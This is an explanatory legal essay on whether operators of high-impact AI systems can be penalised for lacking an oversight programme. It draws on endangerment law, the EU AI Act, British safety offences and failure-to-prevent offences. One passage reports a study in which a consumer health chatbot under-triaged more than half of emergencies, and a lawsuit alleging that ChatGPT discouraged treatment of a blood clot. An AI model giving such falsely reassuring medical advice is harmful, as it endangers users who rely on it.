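# Liability for running high-impact AI systems without an oversight programme

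## What endangerment liability for an AI operator means

Endangerment liability is legal responsibility for creating a danger, whether or not anyone comes to harm. For example, a court can convict a drunk driver who got home without causing an accident. Several laws and proposals now extend this idea to artificial intelligence, so that a company running a high-impact AI system may face a penalty because it had no one assessing the system, monitoring it or able to switch it off. The legal question is whether an operator can be penalised merely for having no oversight programme, or whether harm must come first.

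Few statutes use the term "ethics oversight", although it is a common label for what such a company lacks. Depending on the law, a company may need risk management, human oversight, an ethics committee or a published safety framework, and it can have any one of these without the others.

### A triage service that nobody reviews

A hypothetical company has built an AI system that gives emergency triage advice, and offers it under its own name. Twenty million people use it. A user types in symptoms, and the system recommends an ambulance, a doctor's appointment or rest at home. No clinician at the company samples the answers, no one reads the complaints, and no employee has the authority to take the service offline. No patient is known to have been harmed so far.

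Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) describes a test of one such service, ChatGPT Health, a consumer health tool from OpenAI. Three physicians determined the correct urgency for 60 written scenarios, and researchers ran each one under 16 conditions, for a total of 960 interactions. The tool did well on textbook emergencies such as stroke, but it under-triaged more than half of the cases that the physicians judged to need emergency care. In one asthma scenario, its explanation mentioned early signs of respiratory failure, but it still advised waiting.

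The study used written cases rather than patients, and OpenAI may have changed the model since. It also did not examine how OpenAI oversees the tool. The number of people using the tool is uncertain. Mount Sinai cites an OpenAI figure of about 40 million daily users, but *ChatGPT Health fails to escalate half of medical emergencies, research finds* describes a release to a small group of early users, so the larger number probably counts health questions to ChatGPT in general.

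### Operators and high-impact systems

The operator of an AI system is whoever runs it and controls its use. Statutes usually divide that role. The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), or EU AI Act, separates providers from deployers. In the definitions on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, a provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority, other than for personal, non-professional purposes. (The Act also has the word "operator", but stretches it to importers, distributors and others in the supply chain.)

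The triage company is a provider. A user asking about his own chest pain is not a deployer, because his use is personal. An ambulance service that licensed the system to sort its calls would be a deployer, with duties of its own. The roles are less clear when a company outsources development. *Subject Roles in the EU AI Act* (2025) observes that the phrase about having a system developed does not specify how much control over the contractor makes the client a provider.

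A high-impact AI system is one whose failure could seriously affect many people. One way legislators identify such systems is by their use. The EU AI Act lists categories of high-risk system, and the list, as reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, includes "emergency healthcare patient triage systems". Examples on the European Commission's *Essential Services* page include a tool that ranks patients in an emergency department and a chatbot that judges the urgency of contacts with emergency mental health services. Both belong to emergency services, so a consumer app might fall outside that entry, but it could still count as high-risk if it is a medical device. A tool that meets both descriptions must satisfy both sets of rules, according to Osborne Clarke's *EU draft guidelines sharpen high-risk AI classification for medtech and digital health* (2026), a law firm's reading of the Commission's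 non-binding draft. The duties apply only from December 2027 for the listed uses and August 2028 for medical devices.

*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) sets out the Act's other measures, which concern general-purpose models (those that people can adapt to many tasks). The Act presumes a large market impact once a model is available to 10,000 registered business users in the Union. It presumes "high-impact capabilities" once training has taken more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps). Regulators can also assess capability directly by comparing a model with the most advanced ones in technical tests.

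If the triage system were a small specialised model that the company offered to the public, it would fall below the computing threshold, have few business customers, and rival the most advanced models only at triage. Twenty million people would still depend on it. Only a test based on use, or one that counted ordinary users, would cover it.

### What an oversight programme contains

An oversight programme is a standing arrangement to assess, monitor and correct an AI system, with named people who have the power to stop it. Its usual parts are these:

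- Risk assessment, before launch and after significant changes. The triage company would have to find out how often its system tells people with heart attacks to rest.
- Responsible staff, with the training to recognise a bad answer and the authority to act on it.
- Monitoring of the system in use, for instance by having clinicians review a sample of each week's advice.
- Incident handling: a way to receive complaints, investigate them, fix the cause and, where the law requires it, tell a regulator.
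- Power to stop the system, which someone on duty can use without first winning an argument with the sales department.
- Outside review by people whose pay and promotion do not depend on the product.

The European Union's Act covers most of this in several articles, including Article 9 on risk management, Article 14 on human oversight, Article 17 on quality management and Article 26 on deployers. The digital-rights group Homo Digitalis (2025) also lists record-keeping, accuracy, security and a conformity assessment, which is a check against the Act's requirements before the system goes on the market. For most of the listed uses, the provider may do this check itself, so a company can comply without outside review.

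### Degrees of fault

Failing to have an oversight programme is an omission, and criminal law limits liability for omissions. The *Model Penal Code*, an American template for state criminal law, allows liability for an omission alone only where the offence expressly covers it or another law imposes a duty to act. Prosecutors therefore cannot charge a company just for lacking a programme until a legislature creates a duty to have one.

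Legislatures must then decide how much fault to require. Negligence is a failure to take reasonable care. According to AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability*, courts weigh how foreseeable the risk was, how grave the harm could be and how burdensome the safeguards were. All three factors weigh against the triage company, since wrong advice is foreseeable and could be fatal, and a few clinicians cost little compared with running a service for 20 million people. The company could not defend itself by saying that its competitors have no reviewers either. Kierans and colleagues describe a 1932 American case about a tugboat without a working radio receiver. Few tugs carried one, but the court still found a breach of care because a receiver cost so little compared with the lost cargo.

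Courts often treat the breach of a safety statute as strong or even conclusive evidence of negligence when the harm is of the kind the statute was meant to prevent, according to an article in the legal-affairs publication Lawfare. A law that requires an oversight programme can thus help an injured patient in a civil suit, even if the law itself provides only for fines.

Gross negligence is a serious departure from the care that the situation required, though definitions vary. Another Lawfare article describes it as a failure to use even slight care, while the *Model Penal Code* defines criminal negligence as a "gross deviation" from what a reasonable person would do. Recklessness also requires that the person know of a substantial and unjustifiable risk and disregard it.

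The requirement of awareness gives AI operators a reason not to monitor their systems. A company that learns its triage system misses heart attacks and carries on is reckless, while one that never looked may be only negligent. The doctrine of wilful blindness narrows this gap because, as Just Security's *Artificial Guilt* explains, prosecutors may prove knowledge by showing that a defendant deliberately avoided learning the facts. The doctrine does not help much against managers who never thought about the matter. Awareness can also be hard to prove. Indiana prosecutors charged Ford with reckless homicide after a fatal Pinto fuel-tank fire, arguing that executives knew of the design flaw, but the jury acquitted. A duty to monitor avoids much of this difficulty because failing to monitor is itself a breach.

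Strict liability is liability for harm without proof of fault. For example, a tiger's owner must pay for the injuries it causes, no matter how good the cage was.

The type of sanction is a separate choice from the degree of fault. Under administrative sanctions, a regulator may fine the operator, order changes or take the system off the market. A civil claim usually ends in money for the person harmed. A criminal conviction adds public condemnation and can send individuals to prison. Slabe (2026), in *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm*, argues that damages only move money between two parties, whereas a criminal court can also put a company on probation and order it to build a compliance programme under supervision. But a regulator with strong powers can order much the same thing, so the condemnation is the more distinctive part of his case.

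### Concrete and abstract danger

In *Criminalizing Endangerment*, the legal philosopher R. A. Duff says that one person endangers another by creating a significant risk of harm, through an act or an omission. The harm need not occur, and the person responsible need not have noticed the risk. Duff contrasts this with an attack, which aims at harm. Endangerment is blameworthy because it shows a lack of proper concern for other people's interests, and that description fits the triage company fairly well.

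Laws differ on how real the danger must be. Duff and Marshall (2015), in *‘Abstract Endangerment’, Two Harm Principles, and Two Routes to Criminalisation*, imagine a driver who rounds a blind corner on the wrong side of the road. If another car is coming and the two narrowly miss, the danger is concrete because a particular person was at risk. If the road is empty, the driving is still dangerous, but the danger is abstract. German law has an offence for each kind of danger. Driving while unfit through drink carries up to one year in prison, without proof that anyone was nearby. If the driver thereby endangers another person or valuable property, the maximum rises to five years.

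The triage company's system might create a concrete danger by telling a woman with symptoms of a heart attack to lie down, even if her daughter ignores the advice and calls an ambulance, and the woman recovers fully. To prove concrete danger, a prosecutor has to find that woman or someone like her. Under a rule based on abstract danger, the prosecutor only has to show that the company ran a triage system without the required programme.

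A rule of that kind makes proof easier, but it also covers people who endangered no one. Duff and Marshall discuss the hard case of a driver who is over the legal alcohol limit but knows, perhaps from tests, that the amount does not impair her. Her driving is neither harmful nor dangerous, so the only harm-based reason to punish her is that a firm limit prevents accidents overall. Defenders of such rules assume that a legislature judges risk better than the individual does, and Fissell argues in *Abstract risk and the politics of the criminal law* that they must show this in each case.

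In *AI Systems and Criminal Liability*, Sachoulidou (2024) considers an offence of releasing an AI system that has unlimited learning possibilities and lacks sufficient safeguards. Courts would not have to trace an injury back through many developers and an opaque model. She also warns that the offence could hold back useful systems and extend criminal law too far.

The over-breadth objection seems weaker against AI operators than against drivers, at least for systems like the triage service. The driver in the hard case knows she is safe. An operator that has never assessed its system or checked its output has no basis for believing the system is safe, so it is more like the driver on the blind corner. The objection remains strong against a law that makes liability depend on paperwork. Under such a law, a small firm whose engineers test carefully but have written no formal policy could be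 guilty, while a careless firm with extensive documentation would not be.

### Four designs

Combining these choices gives four basic designs for a law.

- Design A is a penalty for the missing programme alone. The authority proves that the operator had a duty to run a programme and did not run an adequate one. American law already treats banks this way: Slabe points out that wilful failure to maintain an adequate anti-money-laundering programme is a federal crime.
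- Design B requires a missing programme plus concrete danger. Italy's AI law of September 2025 gave the government the task of drawing up offences of this type.
- Design C requires harm plus a failure to prove precautions. The prosecutor shows that the AI system caused serious harm, and the operator is guilty unless it proves that it took reasonable care to prevent it. Lawyers call this a failure-to-prevent offence, and Slabe proposes one for AI.
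- Design D is strict liability for harm. The operator pays for the harm its system causes, whatever care it took. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil, whose argument Slabe summarises, wants this rule in civil law for developers of the most advanced AI.

Before any patient is hurt, design A applies to the triage company from the day its duty begins. Design B applies only once someone has been in real danger, and a company without monitoring fails to record near misses. Statistics might supply some of the missing evidence. If 1% of the 20 million users had an emergency in a given year, and the system wrongly reassured 5% of those, 10,000 people would have received dangerous advice. Whether such a calculation could prove concrete danger without a named patient would depend on the wording of the offence and on the court. Nobody has a case under designs C and D at this stage. These designs may still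 influence the company, which has a reason to hire reviewers if it expects to pay for injuries or defend its precautions in court. That reason is weaker if the company is too poor to pay or its managers do not expect to be caught.

All four designs can apply once the system's advice has injured a patient. Design A still penalises the missing programme, but the fine goes to the state and does not compensate the patient. Under design B, the injury is strong evidence that the danger was real. Design C is the worst for the company, which must prove it took precautions when it took none. Design D compensates the patient regardless of how many reviewers the company employed. Both C and D require proof that the advice caused the injury, which is difficult when the patient was already ill.

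Ordinary negligence law remains available alongside all of these. In July 2026 a Florida man, Scott Winters, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had discouraged him from seeking treatment before a life-threatening blood clot in his lungs (CBS News, *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims*, 2026). OpenAI says its chatbot is not intended to replace medical professionals. Winters could seek damages for his injury only after it had happened.

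## Before AI: offences for running a dangerous business without a safety system

Since 1974, British prosecutors have been able to charge an employer with exposing the public to danger before anyone is harmed. Legislators later created related offences for banks that neglect money-laundering controls and for companies that fail to stop bribery or fraud. Most designs for an offence covering AI operators borrow from one of these.

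### The duty to the public

Section 3 of the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974* requires every employer to run its business so that, so far as is reasonably practicable, people outside its workforce "are not thereby exposed to risks to their health or safety". Section 33 makes it an offence to fail in that duty, whether or not anyone is injured.

A case against the Science Museum in London tested how little the prosecution has to prove. The museum had recently lost the legal immunity of Crown bodies, and in November 1989 the arts minister told Parliament that it faced charges after an inspection of its water-cooling plant (Hansard, 1989). Inspectors had found the bacteria that cause legionnaires' disease in two cooling towers. Nobody had caught the disease, and the museum argued that the prosecution had established no actual risk to the public. The Court of Appeal upheld the conviction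 in 1993. Lord Justice Steyn read the word "risks" as covering "a possibility of danger", because a narrower reading would have made the Act much harder to enforce. The offence therefore falls somewhere between abstract and concrete danger, since the prosecution had to prove that these particular towers posed a possible danger, but not that a passer-by had breathed in the bacteria.

The possibility must still be real. In 2008 the Court of Appeal quashed the conviction of a headmaster after a three-year-old pupil jumped from playground steps, injured his head and later died in hospital. The judges regarded the steps as an everyday hazard and held that a fanciful or hypothetical risk is not enough. Later that year, Lord Hope said in the *Chargot* case that the law deals with material risks, which a reasonable person would recognise and guard against.

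As worded, section 3 would apply to the triage company described earlier if it were a British employer. The way the company runs its business may affect its 20 million users, and wrong advice about chest pain is a material risk. A prosecution is less certain. Section 3 is so broad that the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the national workplace-safety regulator, has a separate policy on when to enforce it. HSE says enforcement must take account of its wider priorities.

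### How much precaution is enough

"Reasonably practicable" comes from older case law, mainly a 1949 judgment about a coal mine, *Edwards v National Coal Board*. The employer must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it, and may leave out a precaution only if these are grossly disproportionate to the risk. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"*, a guide for the regulator's own staff, gives two extreme examples: spending £1 million to spare five workers bruised knees is grossly disproportionate, but spending it to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people clearly isn't.

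This test is stricter than ordinary cost-benefit analysis. Suppose that each year clinical reviewers would cost the triage company £30 million and prevent ten deaths, and that officials value preventing a death at £2 million. The benefit is £20 million, so an ordinary analysis would reject the reviewers. Under the 1974 Act the company would probably have to hire them, because a cost of one and a half times the benefit is hardly a gross disproportion. There is no fixed ratio, and HSE expects companies to accept a higher ratio of cost to benefit where the initial risk is larger.

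In most cases inspectors avoid such calculations by comparing the employer with recognised good practice. If a new technology has none, they ask what more the employer could do and presume that it will do it unless the cost is grossly disproportionate. They do not treat the habits of a few unusually careful firms as the legal minimum. For example, if two AI companies had a doctor review every risky answer, their rivals would not automatically have to do the same.

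### What each side has to prove

Section 40 of the Act requires the accused to prove that it was not reasonably practicable to do more. Criminal defendants normally get the benefit of any reasonable doubt, so employers have challenged section 40 more than once. The Court of Appeal's *R. v AH Ltd & Anor* (2021) sets out the arguments.

The main precedent is *Davies v Health and Safety Executive*, in which a reversing digger had crushed a subcontractor at a plant-hire firm. The judges upheld the rule that the owner had to prove he could not reasonably have done more, though they conceded that a jury might convict him while still unsure whether he could have. They reasoned that the prosecution must first prove that the defendant owed a duty and that the business exposed someone to a risk. The remaining facts concern the defendant's own precautions, which he knows best, and in a complicated case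 he may be the only one with the relevant expertise. The judges added that people who enter a regulated business accept its controls, and that the owner did not face prison.

Parliament changed the position on prison in 2008, when it added Schedule 3A to the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974*, which allows an individual to be jailed for up to two years. The House of Lords, then the highest court, nevertheless approved *Davies* in *Chargot*, and in 2021 the Court of Appeal treated that approval as binding. That case concerned a nursing-home resident who died after scalding water entered her bath. The company's barrister pointed out that prosecutors must prove dangerous driving in the usual way, even though road accidents injured 160,597 people in 2018, and that the safety regulator has ample powers to investigate.

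That objection is fair for a bath, because any competent plumber can inspect a valve, but it is weaker for an AI operator. An outsider may need the company's logs, its test results and some help from its engineers to find out how often a triage model misses a heart attack.

*Chargot* began with the death of Shaun Riley, whose dumper truck overturned on a ramp in January 2003 and buried him under its load. The companies argued that the prosecution should have to identify specifically what they had done wrong. According to *R v Chargot*, by the law firm CMS, the courts answered that the Act places a positive burden on employers and does more than discipline them for breaking specific rules. SHP's *Lords’ ruling confirms burden of proof lies with employers* (2008), a report in a safety magazine, quotes Lord Hope's explanation that after an injury "the facts will speak for themselves". If nobody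 has been injured, however, the prosecution has to identify and prove how the employer broke its duty.

Prosecution before harm occurs is therefore possible but harder. To prosecute the triage company, HSE would have to show particular failings, such as the lack of any clinical review, and could not rely only on the fact that the system gives medical advice.

Directors can be guilty alongside the company if they consented to the offence, connived at it or brought it about by neglect. Lord Hope's test for neglect, quoted in SHP, is whether the officer "should have been put on inquiry" about the safety procedures. In *Chargot*, the two companies were fined £75,000 and £100,000, and George Ruttle, a director of both, was fined £75,000.

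### Offences for a missing assessment

*The Management of Health and Safety at Work Regulations 1999* supplement the 1974 Act's general duty on risk with specific rules for the safety system itself. Every employer must make a "suitable and sufficient assessment" of the risks to its workers and to others affected by its business, and review it when circumstances change significantly. The employer must also have arrangements for planning, monitoring and reviewing its safety measures, and appoint competent people to help, with enough time and resources. Employers with five or more staff must put the assessment's main findings and the safety arrangements in writing.

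Section 33 also makes it a crime to contravene safety regulations, so a missing assessment is an offence in itself. This is design A from the previous section, a penalty for the missing programme alone, and British law has had it for decades. In 2017, for example, a vehicle dealer pleaded guilty to failing to provide a suitable and sufficient assessment, according to the Court of Appeal's judgment in *Health And Safety Executive v ATE Truck & Trailer Sales Ltd*.

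Fines can be large even if nobody is injured. The Sentencing Council, which writes guidelines for courts in England and Wales, says that "the offence is in creating a risk of harm". Courts assess the offender's culpability and how serious and likely the harm was, then use turnover to set the fine. The triage company would count as a large organisation if it turned over more than £50 million a year. Having no reviewers at all looks like a systemic failure, which means high culpability. With a risk of death and a medium likelihood, the starting point would be £1.1 million. The number of people at risk could move the case up a category, to a starting point of £2.4 million. The top range for a large company ends at £10 million, but courts may exceed that for a very large one.

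### General endangerment offences

Besides health and safety law, which applies to businesses, many countries have an offence of endangerment that anyone can commit. In the United States, section 211.2 of the *Model Penal Code* covers a person who recklessly does something that "places or may place" someone else in danger of death or serious injury. Pennsylvania uses the same words and treats the offence as a misdemeanour (Pennsylvania General Assembly, *Recklessly endangering another person*). New York has a felony version, which requires a grave risk of death and "a depraved indifference to human life" (New York State Senate, *Reckless endangerment in the first degree*).

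Because of the phrase "may place", the prosecutor does not have to identify a victim who was actually in danger. The prosecutor must still prove that the operator was aware of the risk, which is hard if the operator has never measured its system's errors.

Article 223-1 of the French Penal Code makes it an offence to directly expose another person to an immediate risk of death or permanent disability through a manifestly deliberate breach of a particular safety duty. The duty must come from a statute or an official regulation, so breaching a general obligation to be careful or a company's own rules is not enough. The maximum penalty is one year in prison and a €15,000 fine for an individual, and a €75,000 fine for a company.

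A French prosecutor could not use this article against the triage company until a law required the company to do something specific, such as having clinicians review its system's advice. Deliberateness might then be easier to prove than recklessness is in American law, because a manager could hardly claim not to know whether the company employs any reviewers, even if he had avoided finding out how often its model is wrong. The prosecutor would still have to show that the breach created a direct and immediate risk to somebody. The illness itself need not be imminent, since French courts have convicted employers who exposed workers to asbestos dust. Italy has a more specialised workplace offence, Article 437 of its Penal Code, which punishes deliberately failing to provide accident-prevention equipment.

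### American officers and bank programmes

American courts developed a duty to supervise through food and drug law. In *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of the president of a small drug company that had shipped adulterated and mislabelled products, although the jury could not agree on a verdict against the company itself. He had no personal part in the shipments, but the majority thought it enough that he had a responsible share in the business that produced them.

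*United States v. Park* (1975) concerned the president of Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees. Food and Drug Administration inspectors found rodents in its Baltimore warehouse and wrote to him about it. A few months later, they returned and found rodents again. Park said he had left the matter to subordinates he trusted. The Supreme Court upheld his conviction, for which he had been fined $250, and held that managers in his position must look for and correct violations and also set up measures to prevent them. The government did not have to show that any customer had fallen ill, because the offence covered food kept where it might have become contaminated.

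Under *Park*, an officer can escape liability by showing that he was powerless to prevent the violation, but ignorance is no defence. This rule is severe, and Slabe notes that the Supreme Court has largely confined criminal liability without fault to regulatory offences with modest penalties. A legislature that wanted long prison sentences for AI executives would therefore have difficulty relying on *Park*.

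The Bank Secrecy Act requires banks to maintain an anti-money-laundering programme with internal controls, a compliance officer, staff training and independent testing. A bank that wilfully fails to maintain this programme commits an offence even if nobody launders money through it.

TD Bank's case is an example of the offence. In October 2024 its American businesses pleaded guilty to charges that included failures in their anti-money-laundering programme and, for the bank itself, conspiracy to launder money. Prosecutors found that between January 2018 and April 2024 the bank had left about 92% of its transaction volume, worth about $18 trillion, outside automated monitoring. Senior managers had insisted on keeping the compliance budget flat while the business grew. Three laundering networks moved more than $670 million through the bank's accounts. The bank agreed to pay authorities about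 $3 billion in total and to accept an outside monitor for three years.

The case is only partly an example of punishing a missing programme, because a great deal of laundering also took place. It is hard to know whether the authorities would have demanded anything close to $3 billion for the gaps in monitoring alone. The four required elements are still useful for AI legislation, because an examiner can check them without waiting for a crime. One of them, independent testing, would be new to the triage company, where nobody outside the product team looks at the system.

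### The British failure-to-prevent offences

For most of the twentieth century, English prosecutors who wanted to convict a company of a crime such as fraud had to prove that someone at the very top had a guilty mind. This worked against small family firms, but directors of large companies rarely arranged bribes themselves, and those who preferred not to know about them were fairly safe.

The Bribery Act 2010 avoided the difficulty with a new kind of offence. Under section 7, which took effect in July 2011, a commercial organisation is guilty if a person associated with it pays a bribe to win business for it. Associated persons include employees, agents and subsidiaries that perform services for the organisation. The prosecutor does not have to show that any director knew about the bribe. The organisation has a defence if it proves it had "adequate procedures" to prevent bribery.

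Parliament repeated the structure for the facilitation of tax evasion in the Criminal Finances Act 2017, and for fraud in section 199 of the Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023. Under both later Acts, procedures must be "reasonable" rather than "adequate", and an organisation can argue that it was reasonable to have none. The fraud offence applies only to large organisations, defined as those with at least two of the following: more than 250 employees, more than £36 million in turnover and more than £18 million in assets. As Slabe explains, the prosecution must prove the fraud, the associate's link to the organisation and the intention to benefit it. The organisation then has to prove, on the balance of probabilities, that its procedures were reasonable.

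These laws follow design C, so a company with no procedures commits no offence unless one of its associates breaks the law. They also require a human wrongdoer, which is the main feature that proposals for AI would have to change.

Prosecutors have used the offences sparingly. The Serious Fraud Office, which handles most large cases, obtained its first section 7 conviction when the construction consultancy Sweett Group pleaded guilty in 2015. The oil-services company Petrofac was convicted in 2021, with penalties of about £77 million, and the British arm of the commodities trader Glencore was convicted in 2022. More often, companies have negotiated deferred prosecution agreements, under which prosecutors suspend the charge in return for payment and reform. Rolls-Royce agreed to pay almost £500 million in 2017, and Airbus agreed to pay British authorities about €1 billion in 2020.

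During the first ten years of section 7, only one company asked a jury to accept its procedures as adequate. Skansen Interiors, a refurbishment firm of about 30 people, argued that a business of its size did not need elaborate controls. The jury convicted it in 2018. By then it had no assets, and the judge imposed no punishment.

The tax offence took effect in September 2017, and the first charge came in August 2025, against an accountancy firm in the north of England. The fraud offence applies only to conduct since September 2025, so there had been little time for trials by 2026.

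Slabe concedes that offences like these rarely produce convictions, and says their purpose is to change how companies behave. That may well be right, but with one jury verdict in a decade, companies have had to learn what "adequate" means from government guidance and from lawyers, who have some incentive to recommend more paperwork.

### Compliance credit and directors' duties

American federal law also rewards programmes at sentencing. The US Sentencing Guidelines for organisations date from 1991, and since 2004 they have described an "effective compliance and ethics program". Few legal texts use the word "ethics" in this context, but the programme's elements are mostly managerial: written standards, board oversight, a senior person in charge, training, monitoring, a way to report concerns without fear of retaliation, discipline, and a response when something goes wrong. The organisation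 must also assess its risks periodically.

The reward works through a culpability score, which starts at five points. An effective programme takes off three. A company with a base fine of $10 million and a score of five would face a range of $10 million to $20 million. With a score of two, the range would be $4 million to $8 million. The programme is only a mitigating factor, so a company that lacks one and commits no offence owes nothing under the guidelines.

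Company law gives directors a duty of oversight too. In *Caremark* (1996), a healthcare company had paid about $250 million after allegations that it paid doctors for referrals. The Delaware judge wrote that directors must try in good faith to set up a system that brings legal problems to their attention. They are liable only if they have no such system or consciously ignore its reports, so most claims fail.

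*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) is an exception, and its facts somewhat resemble the triage company's. Listeria in Blue Bell ice cream had killed three people. The complaint alleged that the board had no food safety committee and no regular process for hearing about food safety, even though ice cream was the company's only product. The Delaware Supreme Court allowed the case to proceed.

Directors owe this duty to the company, however, so the public cannot sue for a breach of it. Shareholders sue on the company's behalf, and any damages go to the company. The families of the people who died would have to sue under ordinary product-liability or negligence law. A court asks whether the directors' neglect harmed the business, so if an AI operator's errors mainly harmed strangers who never sued, its shareholders might have no claim.

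### Why liability for harm may be too weak

If injured people can sue, it is not obvious why the law should also punish a missing programme. The economist Steven Shavell gave an influential answer in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984). He compared how damages after an accident and safety rules that apply beforehand make firms careful.

Shavell sees two advantages in liability, which are that firms usually know their own risks and costs better than a regulator does, and that courts spend money only on accidents that happen. Safety rules work better when a firm could cause more harm than it can pay for, or when victims are unlikely to sue because the harm is spread thinly, appears late or is hard to trace. Many activities have some features that favour liability and others that favour safety rules, so he recommends using both.

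An example shows how much a firm's limited assets can matter. A firm runs an AI system that has a 1% chance each year of causing a loss of 10 billion. An oversight programme would cost 5 million a year and halve that chance. The firm has assets of 500 million and must pay for any loss, whether or not it was careless, until those assets run out.

| Yearly figures | No programme | With programme |
|---|---|---|
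| Chance of the loss | 1% | 0.5% |
| Expected loss to society | 100 million | 50 million |
| Expected damages paid by the firm | 5 million | 2.5 million |
| Cost of the programme | 0 | 5 million |
| Total expected cost to the firm | 5 million | 7.5 million |

The programme costs 5 million and reduces society's expected losses by 50 million. The firm itself would save only 2.5 million, so it skips the programme. A firm with assets of more than 1 billion would run it, because halving the risk would save that firm more than the programme costs.

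A penalty for the missing programme can make up the difference of 2.5 million. If inspectors detect a missing programme 10% of the time, the fine must be at least 25 million, since a tenth of 25 million is 2.5 million. The firm can afford that, although it could not pay for the disaster. At a detection rate of 1%, the fine would have to be 250 million. Below 0.5%, the required fine would exceed everything the firm owns, so no fine would work.

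The result depends partly on the liability rule. Under a negligence rule, a firm that ran a proper programme would owe nothing after an accident, so the programme would save it the whole 5 million in expected damages and just cover its own cost. That assumes a firm without a programme always has to pay after an accident. If there were only an even chance that someone would trace the loss to the firm and win in court, the saving would fall back to 2.5 million. The calculation also leaves out managers' concern for their reputation or their jobs, which may matter to them too.

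van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung apply the argument about assets to developers of the most capable AI in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (2024). They add that judges sometimes limit liability for enormous losses, and that victims may struggle to link an injury to a particular model or never learn that AI was involved. They would choose regulation over civil liability if they had to pick one, but they favour having both.

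Shavell's point about knowledge is still a reason to avoid detailed rules, because a regulator is unlikely to know the best way to make a triage model safer. A regulator enforcing a duty to run an oversight programme would need to know less. It would have to check that competent people are testing the system and can stop it, but could leave the technical choices to them. It would still need enough inspectors. If the figures in the example are in pounds, even a £10 million fine, the top of the ordinary British range for a large company, would be enough to deter companies only if inspectors caught at least one missing programme in four.

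## 2016 to 2021: voluntary ethics boards and the first proposals for operator liability

In the late 2010s, AI companies had no general duty to run an oversight programme. Data-protection and medical-device rules applied to some systems, but otherwise companies could decide whether to have anyone supervise their AI products, even those with millions of users. Many large companies did set up some form of oversight, which they called AI ethics. By 2021 the European Parliament had proposed making operators pay for the harm their systems cause, and lawyers in Singapore were discussing possible criminal offences.

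### What companies set up

An AI ethics programme usually included a list of principles. Google published its list in June 2018, after employees protested against a contract to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon. Some companies added a research team, an internal committee to review sensitive projects, or a board of outside experts. The company chose the members of these groups, decided what they could see and could disband the groups whenever it liked. American regulators could in theory accuse a company of deceiving consumers if it broke a published promise, but that risk applied only to companies that had made one.

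Google announced an outside ethics board, the Advanced Technology External Advisory Council, on 26 March 2019, with eight members and four meetings planned for the year. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition against one member, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, because of her views on transgender people and immigrants. Another member withdrew. Google dissolved the council on 4 April, nine days after announcing it and before it had met.

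Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, had more success at first. It set up a board of outside experts in 2018, and in June 2019 the board advised against putting face recognition on body cameras because the technology was not reliable enough. Axon agreed to hold off. In 2022 the company consulted the board about a small police trial of drones carrying Tasers, and the members voted eight to four against it. A gunman then killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, and in early June Axon's chief executive announced that the company would develop such drones for schools. Within days nine board members resigned and Axon paused the project.

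Internal teams were no more permanent. Microsoft's ethics and society team had about 30 people in 2020, and the company laid off the last of them in March 2023. In July 2023, OpenAI created a team to work on controlling AI systems much more capable than people, and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had then secured. OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, after both of the team's leaders left. Neither company needed anyone's permission to close its team. Closing a team does not necessarily end oversight, since Microsoft kept a separate office that writes its rules on responsible AI.

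### Ethics washing

Critics call it "ethics washing" when a company uses ethical language to look responsible, or to persuade legislators that they need not act, without changing what it does. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger made this accusation in 2019 about an expert panel he belonged to, which wrote the European Commission's ethics guidelines for AI. He had helped to draft "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should rule out, such as lethal autonomous weapons. According to Metzinger, members from industry pressed for the term "red lines" to be removed, and the final text referred only to critical concerns.

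Defenders of ethics boards reply that a board can change decisions if it has defined powers. American universities offer a model, because no university official may approve a federally funded study on human subjects that a research ethics committee has rejected. Axon's board, by contrast, had influence over face recognition because the company chose to listen, and it lost that influence when the chief executive decided to ignore it. A triage company could give its clinical board a veto over each new version of the model, which would be more useful than a quarterly meeting to discuss values. But the company could also withdraw the veto, whereas a university cannot abolish its committee's power, which comes from federal regulations.

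The public record probably makes voluntary ethics boards look worse than they are, because newspapers report resignations but not the products that companies quietly abandon on a board's advice. Even so, the well-known cases give little reason to expect a voluntary board to survive a serious conflict with management.

### The European Parliament's plan for operators

On 20 October 2020 the European Parliament adopted resolutions on AI ethics and AI liability. The ethics resolution raised the possibility of a European certification of ethical compliance, according to *EP’s Resolutions on Ethical Framework, Civil Liability and Intellectual Property Rights*. The liability resolution, *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence* (2020), contained a complete draft regulation. Parliament reports that it passed by 626 votes to 25, with 40 abstentions. The draft had no legal force by itself,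 because normally only the Commission can propose EU laws.

The draft placed liability on operators because they control a risk, much as a car owner does. It distinguished front-end operators, who have some control over the risk of running the system and benefit from its use, from back-end operators, who continuously define the technology's features and supply data and essential support. If a transport company ran driverless buses, it would be the front-end operator, and a firm that kept updating the driving software could be the back-end operator. An injured pedestrian could claim the full amount from either, and the two would then divide the cost according to how much control each had.

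Under the draft, operators of high-risk systems would be strictly liable. It defined these systems as autonomous ones with a significant potential to cause harm that is random and "goes beyond what can reasonably be expected". Operators could not avoid liability by proving diligence or by arguing that the system had acted on its own. The only general defence was force majeure, an extraordinary event outside anyone's control.

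The strict rule applied only to systems on an exhaustive list, which the European Parliament left blank for the Commission to fill. Axel Voss (2020), the member responsible for the resolution, had listed drones, highly automated vehicles, traffic management systems, autonomous robots and machines that clean public places in his first draft. Nearly all of these move about in public, and the list did not include systems that give medical advice.

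The adopted text capped compensation at €2 million for death or injury, and at €1 million for property damage or for serious non-physical harm that led to a provable economic loss. Victims of the same incident would share these sums. If a driverless bus injured ten people and each lost €500,000, their losses would total €5 million, but each would receive only €200,000. Voss's first draft capped compensation for injuries at €10 million, enough to compensate all ten in full.

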